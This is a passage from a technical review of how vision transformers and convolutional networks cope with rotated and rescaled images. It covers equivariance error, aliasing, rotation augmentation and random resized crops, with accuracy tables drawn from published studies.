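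Local equivariance error (LEE) reveals little about how a model handles quarter turns. For example, a model's probability for the correct class could be cos²θ when the image is rotated by θ. This curve is flat at θ = 0, so the model has no local error on upright images, yet the probability is zero at 90°. Gruver and colleagues prove that a Lie derivative of zero for every possible input guarantees equivariance at every angle. However, those inputs include images already tilted by 45°, and they measured LEE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They call the measure "only a proxy" for equivariance to large transformations. Maheshwari's ViT-B/16 also lost accuracy more slowly over the first 5° than at any larger angle tested, so a measurement on upright images covers the range where accuracy falls most slowly.

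### Aliasing

Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the local error to aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. If a grid is too coarse for a fine pattern, the samples look like a coarser pattern that isn't there. With 16 sample points across a picture, 12 stripes produce the same samples as 4. If the 12 stripes move right by a quarter of their spacing, the 4 false stripes move left three times as far. A layer that samples this coarsely cannot be equivariant to small shifts, because its output moves by the wrong distance in the wrong direction.

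In general, a grid with s samples can represent patterns of up to s/2 cycles. A pattern with n cycles beyond that limit shows up at a lower frequency, Alias(n), and for a shift along one axis it adds an error proportional to

(strength of the pattern)² × (Alias(n) − n)².

Patterns below the limit have Alias(n) = n and add nothing. In the striped example, n is 12 and Alias(n) is −4. The minus sign means the direction is reversed.

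A ViT's patch embedding takes one sample every 16 pixels. Each output channel therefore has 14 samples across a 224-pixel image, so anything finer than 7 cycles across the image can alias. Later layers keep the same grid but add to the problem, because applying a non-linear function to each value separately creates finer patterns, which may be too fine for the grid. For example, squaring a sine wave doubles its frequency.

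Aliasing can contribute to the loss when an image is rotated slightly or rescaled, but it can't explain the loss at 90°, because a quarter turn only moves each pixel to another pixel's position. Gruver and colleagues make the same point about shifts by whole pixels, which don't reveal any aliasing in layers that keep the full grid. The loss at 90° must come from weights that treat horizontal and vertical patterns differently.

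Convolutional networks alias too, which may be why their built-in structure gives them so little advantage. Gruver and colleagues measured local equivariance error (LEE) in 410 trained classifiers, including ViTs and convolutional networks. More accurate models had lower LEE, and the two architectures did not differ significantly at the same accuracy. Some ViTs had lower LEE than convolutional networks even for shifts, which convolution is supposed to handle. The pattern also held for rotation and shearing, and for alternative measures with transformations of up to 10 pixels. These results don't conflict with the slightly larger losses of supervised ViTs at 90°, because LEE does not apply to rotations that large.

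### Architecture or training data?

A network that is almost never given sideways pictures gains little from treating them like upright ones, and using orientation even helps it. Nordström and colleagues trained two kinds of modified ViT with built-in equivariance to quarter turns. In the first, the prediction is fully invariant. In the second, the patch embedding and the first half of the layers are equivariant, but the later layers can use orientation. The second kind was more accurate on upright ImageNet pictures, by 0.3 points for ViT-H (85.0% against 84.7%) and 0.5 for ViT-L (84.5% against 84.0%).

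Results for the second kind also show that the patch embedding is only part of the explanation. Its patch embedding satisfies RE = EQ exactly, so a quarter turn changes the tokens predictably. Yet random quarter turns lowered accuracy by 13.4 points for ViT-H and 13.6 for ViT-L, slightly more than the 12.6 and 13.4 points for the ordinary ViTs. An equivariant patch embedding still passes on the orientation of every edge, and the later layers evidently learned to rely on it.

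The architecture doesn't prevent a ViT from learning to classify rotated images accurately. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained ViT on handwritten digits rotated to every angle, and it misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Published error rates for six convolutional networks with built-in rotation symmetry ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%.

Training also matters more than some deliberate architectural changes. One such change blurs a convolutional network's features before each reduction in resolution to reduce aliasing. Gruver and colleagues found that the blurring lowered the equivariance error for shifts, but that larger models, more data and better training recipes could lower it further. One of these recipes relied heavily on mixing pairs of images, which has no obvious connection to shifts or rotations.

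Djolonga and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining data more directly, though only for convolutional networks. They pretrained two ResNets on between 1.28 million and 13 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them on SI-Score's pasted objects. With more pretraining data, accuracy varied less across the objects' angles and sizes. The improvement was greater for the larger network, and for size it was greatest for objects covering 10–20% of the picture. Each comparison used the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the change. Larger datasets presumably include more objects at unusual angles and sizes, but the researchers did not test which images made the difference.

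No one appears to have published the same experiment for ViTs, though the small losses of DINOv2 fit the pattern.

The training images may also explain why ViTs handle enlarged objects better than shrunken ones. A random resized crop covers at most the whole picture, so it almost never makes objects smaller. Djolonga and colleagues point out that objects therefore differ in size between training and ordinary testing, which uses a fixed central crop. Testing at a higher resolution often raised their models' accuracy on ObjectNet.

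The equivariance a model learns in training does not fully carry over to unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance error was higher on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and higher still on tissue samples and retinal scans. The increase was similar for ViTs and convolutional networks.

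## How much of the rotation gap does training on rotated images close?

Fine-tuning a pretrained ViT on rotated images closes about 70–90% of the gap between its upright and rotated accuracy, at least on small datasets. In a 2023 experiment, training a ViT from scratch on rotated ImageNet photographs closed only 19% of the gap. Training on rotated images also tends to lower accuracy on upright ones, by half a point to 15 points, so it improves overall accuracy only if enough of the images the model is used on are rotated.

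### How the method works

Rotation augmentation changes only the training loop. Each time the program reaches a picture, it

1. draws a random angle from a chosen range, such as ±30° or ±180°,
2. rotates the picture by that angle and fills the empty corners,
3. runs the model on the rotated picture and computes the loss against the original label,
4. adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss.

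The next pass over the data draws new angles. The finished model is no larger or slower than one trained on upright pictures.

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss ℓ(f(x), y) over pictures x and labels y. Rotation augmentation instead minimises

E[ℓ(f(gx), y)],

where g is a random rotation and E is the average over pictures, labels and rotations.

If every rotation is equally likely in training, an image's angle carries no information about its class. Ignoring what rotation does to the image corners, the classifier with the lowest possible expected loss is then exactly invariant to rotation. Random quarter turns likewise make the best classifier invariant to quarter turns, but a limited range such as ±30° does not guarantee invariance. Within that range, a car pointing almost straight down can only come from a photograph in which it was already steeply tilted,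 so its orientation still helps predict the class.

Real networks only approximate this ideal classifier, because they learn from a limited number of pictures and training passes. The loss also compares the prediction for each rotated copy with the label, not with the predictions for other copies, so nothing forces those predictions to agree on a new picture. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, measured how often predictions stayed the same under quarter turns in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The figure was 66% without rotated training images and 90% after training with random quarter turns.

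Training on rotated images changed the network's internal features less than it changed the predictions. Hölzl and colleagues tested how well a linear map could predict the features of a rotated image from those of the upright one. The map explained 28% of the variation without augmentation and 37% with it, compared with 96% in a version of ConvNeXt with built-in equivariance.

The range of angles determines how often the model trains on nearly upright pictures. With angles drawn evenly from ±180°, only one copy in 36 lies within 5° of upright. Over 300 passes, that is about eight nearly upright copies of each picture. Random quarter turns leave about 75 upright. A third option is to rotate each picture only with probability p, which makes the objective

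(1 − p) × loss on upright pictures + p × loss on rotated ones.

A smaller p protects upright accuracy at the expense of rotated accuracy.

How the empty corners of a rotated image are filled also matters. Engstrom and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images with either black corners or corners filled with a reflection of the image. Accuracy fell significantly when the test images had the other kind. Picking one of the two fills at random for each training image roughly matched the better result in both tests. Augmentation may therefore help less than a benchmark suggests if the images in use have corners unlike those in training.

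### Fine-tuning pretrained ViTs

The most complete figures for ViTs come from two related papers. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) reports results for a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned with and without rotations of up to 180° in either direction. It covers three datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, with a hundred. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (Panigrahi and Mondal, 2024) covers only quarter turns. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without augmentation to the result with it.

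| Dataset | Rotations in training | Upright accuracy | Rotated accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | any angle | 98.1% → 96.3% | 63.6% → 93.7% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | any angle | 87.9% → 82.6% | 55.9% → 78.4% | 70% |
| STL-10 | any angle | 98.3% → 97.9% | 76.7% → 94.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | quarter turns | 98.1% → 96.6% | 69.0% → 95.6% | 91% |
| STL-10 | quarter turns | 98.3% → 97.7% | 78.6% → 95.8% | 87% |

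The rotated scores in the first three rows are averages over eight angles spaced 45° apart, and those in the last two are averages over the four quarter turns. Both averages include the upright view. Leaving it out makes every gap larger but raises the shares by at most about 2 points. The untreated model in the 2023 paper was trained on rotations of up to 10°, so a model trained without any rotation might start from a slightly larger gap.

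In that paper, rotated accuracy after augmentation was still 2.6 to 4.2 points below upright accuracy. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because rotating by four of the eight test angles blurs the picture and cuts off its corners. Even a system that first turned each picture to a standard orientation lost 0.4 to 1.1 points. But Panigrahi and Mondal's augmented ViT had also not become fully invariant to rotation. Quarter turns don't blur or crop the picture, yet the model's accuracy on them averaged 1.0 points below upright accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points below for STL-10.

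Training on only the eight test angles worked slightly better than training on all angles. On CIFAR-100, it closed 76% of the rotation gap instead of 70%, and it lowered accuracy on upright images by 4.5 points instead of 5.3. However, the test favours the narrower training because it includes none of the angles in between.

ResNet-50 benefited about as much as the ViT. Training with rotations at any angle closed 82% of its gap on CIFAR-10, 71% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on STL-10. The ViT's gains contradict a claim in *Rotation Invariant Transformer for Recognizing Object in UAVs* (2023), a paper on drone images, that simple random rotation of the input is "not applicable" to ViTs. The paper argues that cutting a rotated image into patches makes the problem worse. Patches do make rotation harder to handle, but a pretrained ViT can evidently learn to handle it.

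### Training from scratch on ImageNet

Without pretraining, the results are very different. In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) trained a ViT-B/16 and eight convolutional networks on ImageNet, once on upright images and once on images rotated to random angles. They blacked out everything outside a central circle, in training and testing, so that the models could not infer the angle from the corners. They tested every model at 2° intervals of rotation and averaged the results.

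The ViT trained on upright images scored 69.1% on upright test images and 45.9% on rotated ones. Training on rotated images raised the rotated score only to 50.3%, which closes 19% of the gap. The same training closed between 59% and 78% of the gap for the eight convolutional networks.

Tuggener and colleagues suggest that the ViT did so badly because ViTs need more training examples than convolutional networks and random rotation makes the task harder to learn. Their training set-up probably contributed too, since they used no augmentation other than rotation, and an upright accuracy of 69.1% is low for this model. ViTs trained on ImageNet alone usually rely on heavy augmentation, so a modern training recipe might close considerably more of the gap.

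The team does not report the rotated-trained ViT's accuracy on upright images. Three ResNets trained the same way scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher on upright images than on rotated ones. If the ViT's gap was similar, its upright accuracy fell to about 51 or 52%, a loss of 17 or 18 points, compared with a gain of 4.4 points on rotated images.

The only other ImageNet result for a ViT trained on rotated images comes from *REViT*. A ViT-S trained from scratch for 300 epochs with rotations and flips reached 72.1% on the ordinary validation set, while DeiT-S, with the same number of parameters, reaches 79.9%. The difference may mean that training on rotated images substantially lowers accuracy on upright ones, but the two recipes differ in other ways, and *REViT* reports neither a control trained without rotations nor accuracy on rotated images. The missing experiment is to train a ViT with a strong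 modern recipe, with and without full rotation, and test both versions on upright and rotated ImageNet.

Training on rotated images also helped the convolutional networks on smaller datasets. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, rotation cut their average accuracy from 86.7% to 16.5%. Cars are nearly always upright in photographs, and most of the networks failed almost completely at tilts beyond 20°. Rotated training raised accuracy on rotated images to 61.8%, closing 65% of the gap. On Oxford Pet, where cats and dogs lie and sit in many positions, the gap was smaller and rotated training closed 47% of it.

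### Rotated digits

In *REViT*, a small ViT trained without augmentation scored 81.3% on Rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits at random angles. Augmenting the training data with random shifts and rotations in steps of 45° raised accuracy to 91.7%. The paper's equivariant models exceeded 98%.

Extra rotated copies help a small ViT when training data are scarce. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 8.3%, though some of that drop may be due to the shifts. These figures can't be used to calculate how much of the rotation gap was closed, because the training digits are already rotated and there is no score on upright digits for comparison.

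The comparison with the equivariant models also overstates the benefit of built-in rotation equivariance. A version of REViT that is equivariant only to shifts scored 96.0%, 4.3 points more than the augmented ViT. Adding equivariance to eight rotations raised the score by about 2 points, to 98.0%.

### Does training on some angles help with others?

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, varied the range of training angles. They trained VMamba from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 130,000 training images. VMamba cuts the picture into patches as a ViT does, but it is not a ViT because it replaces attention with a mechanism that scans the patches along four routes. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap closed, averaged over the three turns.

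| Training angles | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 88.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.8% | – |
| ±30° | 87.8% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 7% |
| ±120° | 86.5% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 52% |
| ±180° | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 77% |

Training on tilts of up to 30° barely helped with sideways and upside-down images, so older ViT recipes that include this range probably offer little protection against sideways photographs. Training on rotations of up to ±120°, which includes both quarter turns but not the half turn, closed 67% of the gap at 90° and 58% at 270°, but only 33% at 180°. The benefit therefore carried over only partly to an angle outside the training range.

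Training with full rotation lowered accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%, and accuracy on turned images was still 1.2 to 1.5 points lower than on upright ones. The validation set has only 5,000 images, so the small differences among the three turned orientations could be noise. The model's outputs also still varied with the angle. A normalised measure of the difference between outputs for upright and turned images fell from 0.45 to 0.18, compared with 0.0003 for an equivariant version of VMamba.

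VMamba closed four times as much of the gap as Tuggener and colleagues' ViT, although both were trained from scratch. Patch-based models trained from scratch therefore do not always give poor results. The two models differ in training method as well as architecture. Zhao and colleagues trained VMamba with several other augmentations, including mixing pairs of images and AutoAugment, which applies a learned selection of image changes.

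### Average and worst-case accuracy

The earliest detailed results, from 2017, cover only convolutional networks. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted images, then measured accuracy on rotations within ±30°, both averaged over random angles and at the worst of 31 angles. They also tried "worst-of-10" training, which randomly transforms each image ten times and trains on the version with the highest loss. The table gives the shares of the gap closed, calculated from their accuracies.

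| Dataset | Random training, average | Random training, worst case | Worst-of-10, average | Worst-of-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 101% | 96% | 102% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 76% | 98% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 17% | 7% | 72% | 52% |

Average accuracy recovers more than worst-case accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, training on randomly rotated images raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 91.1%, slightly above the augmented network's 90.0% accuracy on upright images. But the network misclassified 24% of the images at one or more of the 31 angles.

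Random training lowered the ImageNet network's upright accuracy by 10 points and left it worse on upright images than on tilted ones, which is odd because the training tilts were centred on upright. The same pattern appeared when the team placed every picture on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, so cropping does not explain it. Worst-of-10 training used the same range of rotations and shifts but left upright accuracy practically unchanged at 76.1%. The 10-point loss is therefore avoidable when training on tilted images, and it may be peculiar to this set-up.

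Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because each update needs ten forward passes instead of one. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports a factor of about five. Another option is to add a regularisation term that rewards consistent predictions directly, as *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* does alongside augmentation. The main obstacle to using these results today is that none involves a ViT.

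### Aerial and medical images

Studies of aerial and medical images rarely report all four accuracies for a ViT, so it is mostly unknown how much of the gap training on rotated images closes. The gap may often be small to begin with, as with the blood cells on which Nordström and colleagues tested their ViT.

Breast tissue is a similar case. *REViT* tested a small ViT trained without augmentation on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with and without tumours. For 94% of images, the model gave the same answer before and after a quarter or half turn. The figure was 87% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on rotated digits. The difference is partly because PatchCamelyon has only two classes, so predictions agree by chance more often.

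Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast when their VMamba models outlined regions in images. Rotation lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions by 11 to 46 points on four sets of everyday scenes, but by only 0.1 to 3.0 points on two sets of aerial images. They suggest this is because aerial views have no fixed "up".

Rotation may still matter for large pathology models, which are ViTs pretrained on millions of tissue images. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) compared several of them and found that rotating an image changed the features less in models trained with rotation augmentation. The paper concludes that transformers need augmentation to learn invariance. But it compares existing models, which may also differ in size and training data, and it measures features rather than accuracy.

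Some developers include rotation in training by default. The pathology model PathDino, introduced in *Rotation-Agnostic Image Representation Learning for Digital Pathology* (2023), is trained on images rotated through the full 360°. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) examines the alternative of leaving the model unchanged and averaging its predictions over eight rotated and mirrored views.

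For tissue images, the kind of rotation may matter more than the range of angles. When Hölzl and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on PatchCamelyon, quarter turns lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points and tilts within ±30° lowered it by 4.6. Orientation carries no information in these images, so the larger loss probably comes from blurring and altered corners, which quarter turns avoid.

### When is the upright cost worth paying?

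Hölzl and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how training on rotated images affects accuracy on upright ones, though only for a convolutional network trained from scratch. Across nine datasets, training with random quarter turns lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on upright images by an average of 7.7 points, and training with tilts within ±30° lowered it by 2.0. Quarter turns lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on the six smallest datasets but by at most 1 point on the three largest. Size may not be the only reason, because the three largest contain images of materials, food and tissue, which may have less of a fixed orientation.

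There are two plausible explanations for the loss of accuracy. The network can no longer use orientation as a clue, and it has to learn several appearances of each object in the same number of training steps. The second seems more important here, because a version of ConvNeXt with built-in invariance can't use orientation either, yet it scored 5.3 points higher on average than the ordinary network without augmentation.

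Tuggener and colleagues also found that training on rotated images reduced accuracy on upright images less in larger networks. The loss was 10.2 points for ResNet-18, 7.3 for ResNet-50 and 4.3 for ResNet-152. Pretraining appears to help too. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* reports that training on the full range of rotations does more harm when a network trains from scratch or has many classes to distinguish.

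Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how many of the images in use are rotated. Suppose that share is r. Augmentation raises overall accuracy if

r > upright cost / (upright cost + gain on rotated images).

Tuggener and colleagues call this threshold the breakpoint. The gain for the ViTs below is calculated without the upright view, so it is slightly larger than the first table in this section implies.

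| Model and data | Upright cost (points) | Gain on rotated images (points) | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT, STL-10 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-100 | 5.3 | 26.5 | 17% |
| VMamba, ImageNet-100 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 14% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4.3 | 17.8 | 19% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.3 | 13.6 | 35% |

The ViT that Tuggener and colleagues trained from scratch would have a breakpoint of about 80%, if the estimate of its upright accuracy is right. Augmentation would lower overall accuracy for every model in the table in a photo app where one picture in a hundred is sideways, but would raise it for all of them in a camera that can point in any direction.

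## How much of the scale gap does training on varied sizes close?

Random resized cropping, the standard augmentation, closes most of the gap for enlarged images but little of it for shrunken ones. In a 2019 experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it closed at least 88% of the gap when test images were up to 3.5 times as wide as the training images, but at most 22% when they were smaller than the training images. No one appears to have published the same experiment for ViTs. In the closest one, which used computer-rendered objects, varying the size of half the training objects closed about a quarter of the ViTs' gap, and varying 95% of them closed 54–65%.

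### What a random resized crop does to object size

For each training image, the PyTorch version of the crop draws a fraction s between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely. It cuts out a region with that share of the picture's area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The region is about √s times as wide and as high as the picture, so objects come out larger than if the whole picture had been resized, by a factor of

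1/√s.

A crop of the whole picture leaves objects the same size, a crop of a quarter of it doubles their width, and the smallest crop allowed makes them 3.5 times as wide. Half of all crops enlarge objects by at least 1.36 times, 18% at least double their width, and none shrink them.

Ordinary testing also enlarges the picture slightly, by a factor of 1.14, because it resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. Objects in a square photograph therefore appear in training at between 0.875 and 3.1 times their test size. The range extends a little lower for oblong photographs. For example, a crop that takes in the whole of a 4:3 photograph squeezes an object to 0.66 times its test width and 0.875 times its test height. Training therefore easily covers a zoom-in to 1.75 times but falls well short of a zoom-out to half size.

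This fits the results for ViT-B/16, which lost about 12 points of accuracy when the image shrank by a factor of 1.75 and about 5 when it grew by the same factor. But shrinking also removes detail and adds a border, so the arithmetic alone does not establish the cause.

### The mismatch between training and testing

Objects are usually smaller in testing than in training even if nobody alters the test images. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out by how much. For a square photograph,

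object size in testing / object size in training = √s × 256/224,

which averages about 0.80 over all crops. An ordinary test is therefore already a mild zoom-out, and enlarging the test image should at first help. The average mismatch would disappear at 224/0.80 = 280 pixels. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels did best at 288, the nearest size tested, where it scored 78.4%, compared with 77.0% at 224.

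To check that the crop was responsible, the team trained a second set of ResNet-50s with a fixed-size crop, which varies the object's position but not its size. They trained networks at several resolutions and tested each at other resolutions. The table uses the fixed-size crop as the baseline. Drops are in points, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Trained at (pixels) | Tested at | Relative size | Drop, fixed-size crop | Drop, random resized crop | Share of the gap closed |
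|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 64 | 0.29 | 46.5 | 47.6 | 3% |
| 384 | 128 | 0.33 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 7% |
| 128 | 64 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 25.0 | −2% |
| 224 | 128 | 0.57 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 17% |
| 224 | 384 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.7 | 207% |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 5.8 | −5.0 | 241% |
| 128 | 384 | 3 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 64 | 224 | 3.5 | 38.3 | 7.9 | 88% |
| 64 | 384 | 6 | 55.7 | 39.4 | 35% |

The benefit of random resized crops is large up to an enlargement factor of 3.5, the most that a crop can enlarge an object, and much smaller at a factor of 6. A share above 100% means that the network trained with these crops was more accurate on the enlarged images than the network without them was on images at its training size.

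The crop accounts for only part of the difference between shrinking and enlarging. With the fixed-size crop, the network trained at 224 pixels lost 11.1 points of accuracy when the image shrank to 128 pixels but only 2.9 when it grew to 384, although the two changes are about the same ratio. The random resized crop widened that difference from 8.2 points to 12.3, so about two thirds of the larger difference was present with the fixed-size crop. The crop matters far more when the size changes by a factor of 3. Accuracy fell by about 30 points with either crop when images shrank from 384 to 128 pixels, but when they grew from 128 to 384 it fell by 26.0 points with the fixed-size crop and 3.7 with the random one.

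Most of the accuracy lost on small images comes from lack of training at those sizes, and missing detail explains the rest. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels lost 47.6 points at 64 pixels, scoring 29.4%, while one trained at 64 pixels scored 63.2% at that size. The small images contain enough detail for 63.2%, so lack of training at that size accounts for 33.8 of the 47.6 points, or about 71%. The same calculation at 128 pixels gives 68%. These figures suggest how much training on small images could recover, though a single network that has to handle every size might do worse than one trained for a single size. Retraining only the last layers of the 224-pixel network at 64 pixels raised its accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%.

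These results do not transfer directly to ViTs. A larger input gives a ResNet a larger grid of features to average, but it gives a ViT more tokens and unfamiliar positions, either of which can lower accuracy on its own.

### Is the architecture part of the explanation?

A comparison of 20 ImageNet classifiers suggests that architecture has little to do with tolerance to shrinking. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank the input step by step and recorded each model's "characteristic scale", the smallest relative size at which it still kept a set share of its ordinary accuracy. More accurate models tolerated smaller images, with a correlation of −0.89. The fitted line is

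characteristic scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy,

which gives 0.74 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. After accounting for accuracy, neither the number of parameters nor the architectural family added anything statistically significant.

ViT-B/16, the only plain ViT in the set, was 0.02 below the line. By the paper's formula, this means it tolerates slightly more shrinking than its accuracy predicts, although the paper is inconsistent about what the sign means. With one ViT among 20 models, the study could easily miss a modest difference between ViTs and convolutional networks. It also doesn't compare training with and without varied sizes.

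Vision-language models, which have different training and tasks, also tend to lose more accuracy when images are shrunk than when they are enlarged. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) asked 12 of these models to estimate quantities from pictures of single objects. Enlarging the object to 1.4 times its original size changed accuracy by no more than 2 points for any model, while shrinking it to 0.6 times lowered the accuracy of five models by 3 to 6 points. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested a procedure that rescales an image and cuts it into tiles before the model searches for a small target. GPT-5.6's score rose by 0.08 on images that the procedure did not shrink and fell by 0.14 on images that it did. Random resized crops may not be the cause of these losses, since shrinking an image makes a small target harder for any system to find.

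### How wide should the range of crops be?

Two ViTs "trained with random resized crops" may have trained on different sizes. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found that the standard TensorFlow version draws the crop's height evenly, rather than s, which makes small crops more common. With a lower limit of 0.05, about 36% of TensorFlow's crops at least double an object's width, compared with 21% of PyTorch's.

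Chou trained 522 ViT-S/16 models on ImageNet with different crops and training lengths. The choice between the two versions mattered mainly in short training runs. With the 0.05 limit, the TensorFlow version was 1.8 points behind after 30 epochs (passes over the training images) but level after 300.

The lower limit itself had a similar pattern. The table gives top-1 accuracy on unaltered images with PyTorch's version.

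| Smallest crop allowed | Largest enlargement | 30 epochs | 90 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of the area | 6.3 times | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 68.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| 25% | 2 times | 69.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

After 300 epochs, the harshest of the three crops, with the 2.5% limit, was the best. With the usual test procedure, objects in testing average about 0.78 times their training size under that limit, compared with 0.89 under the 25% limit. Longer training apparently benefits from variety even when it moves the training sizes further from the test size.

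Chou also found that roughly the smallest 5% of crops largely determine how strong the augmentation is. Drawing more crops from near the lower size limit did not make up for raising that limit. The accuracy tests used only ordinary images, so it is unknown how accurate the 522 models would be on zoomed ones. All the models trained with crops that can only enlarge the image content.

### Does the invariance come from cropping or from the data?

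A random resized crop changes an object's position as well as its size, and most of the crop's benefit on ordinary images seems to come from the change in position. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the two effects when they trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
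| Fixed central crop (no augmentation) | 63.5% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Random shift of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Random shift and random size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Varying only the size of the picture recovered 66% of the crop's benefit, and shifting the picture recovered 86%. Varying the size as well as shifting added only 0.2 points. The large benefit from shifting is surprising because convolutional networks are supposed to handle shifts by design.

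The team then measured invariance directly in ResNet-18 and a ViT. Let d be the distance between the network's features for a picture and for its transformed copy, and let b be the distance between the features of two unrelated pictures. Their measure is

invariance = (b − d) / b,

which is 1 if the transformation leaves the features unchanged and 0 if it changes them as much as switching to another picture would. Training without augmentation already made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, and augmentation added only a little for shifts. The paper concludes that invariance comes mainly from the training data.

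The results support a weaker conclusion for changes of size. Standard augmentation "barely increases" invariance to zooming in, but training on the data did not raise average invariance either. Training only made the invariance more consistent from picture to picture. The two architectures had similar invariance to zoom, which fits Kirupakaran's finding.

The crop did little here, although it closed 95% of the gap at a factor of 3 in the experiment by Touvron and colleagues. One reason could be the amount of enlargement. Touvron's network with fixed-size crops lost only 2.9 points at a factor of 1.7, so augmentation had little to recover at moderate sizes, and its large benefits appeared at factors of 2 and above. The two teams also measured different things. Zooming in cuts off part of the picture, which can change the features a great deal without changing the predicted class. Bouchacourt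 and colleagues list the role of scaling among the points their study leaves unclear.

On average, 12% of ImageNet's classes had lower accuracy with random resized crops than without augmentation, and some lost as much as 22 points. The researchers found no pattern among these classes, and choosing augmentations separately for each class did not noticeably improve accuracy.

### Training on shrunken images

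The standard crop cannot shrink objects, so the obvious remedy is to add images in which they are smaller. *InAugment* (Arar, Shamir and Bermano, 2021) tried something close to this with convolutional networks. The method copies random pieces of a training picture, resizes them and pastes them back at random places, so parts of the object appear at several sizes in one image. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the three resized pieces measured 134, 80 and 48 pixels a side. The baseline was AutoAugment, whose operations include rotations and shifts but not resizing.

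To test for zoom-out, they added a border of 64 to 512 pixels to each validation image before the usual resizing. If the border goes on every side, a typical photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to about 0.75 times its size with the narrowest border and 0.27 with the widest. The network trained with AutoAugment alone had what the paper calls a "catastrophic performance drop" at small sizes, while the one also trained on pasted pieces retained significantly more of its accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose from 77.6% to 78.2%. The results on shrunken images appear only as a graph of retained accuracy, so the share of the gap closed can't be calculated exactly.

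The border itself also affected the predictions. When it was black, the AutoAugment network tended to classify the pictures as televisions, so the team filled it with blurred image content for the main test. A network trained on zoomed-out pictures with one kind of border may do worse with another, as happened with the black and reflected corners of rotated images.

The clearest measured gain from training a ViT on varied sizes comes from a different task. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 18 million parameters on ARC-1, a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two to four examples of a hidden rule, such as a reflection, and asks the solver to apply it to a new grid. The team placed each grid at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells. When they also enlarged each grid by a random whole-number factor, the share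 of puzzles solved rose from 48.3% to 54.5%, a gain of 6.2 points, compared with 2.9 from random positions. Results for the final model varied by only about 0.7 points between runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues suggest that varied sizes help so much because a ViT has almost no built-in tolerance for changes in scale, whereas cutting the image into patches gives it some tolerance for shifts. But the 6.2 points don't measure robustness, because the team didn't test the model on sizes missing from its training. The model also answers each puzzle by a vote over 510 views with different sizes and positions, so some of the gain may come from more varied votes. Enlarging a grid of coloured cells by a whole-number factor also loses no detail, unlike shrinking a photograph.

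Training at several resolutions is another way to vary apparent size. *What DINO saw* compares fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 with and without it. Only the versions trained at several resolutions produced features that separated an animal's head from its body at every input size shown. The comparison is visual, with no accuracy figures. The small DINO models tested by Song and colleagues gained 1.2 and 1.5 points of ImageNet accuracy when the input grew from about 256 to 512 pixels, but the comparison included no version trained at a single resolution.

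No published study seems to have trained a ViT on ImageNet with and without zoomed-out pictures and tested both on shrunken ones. The ResNet-50 trained on 64-pixel images suggests the gain could be large.

### Rendered objects

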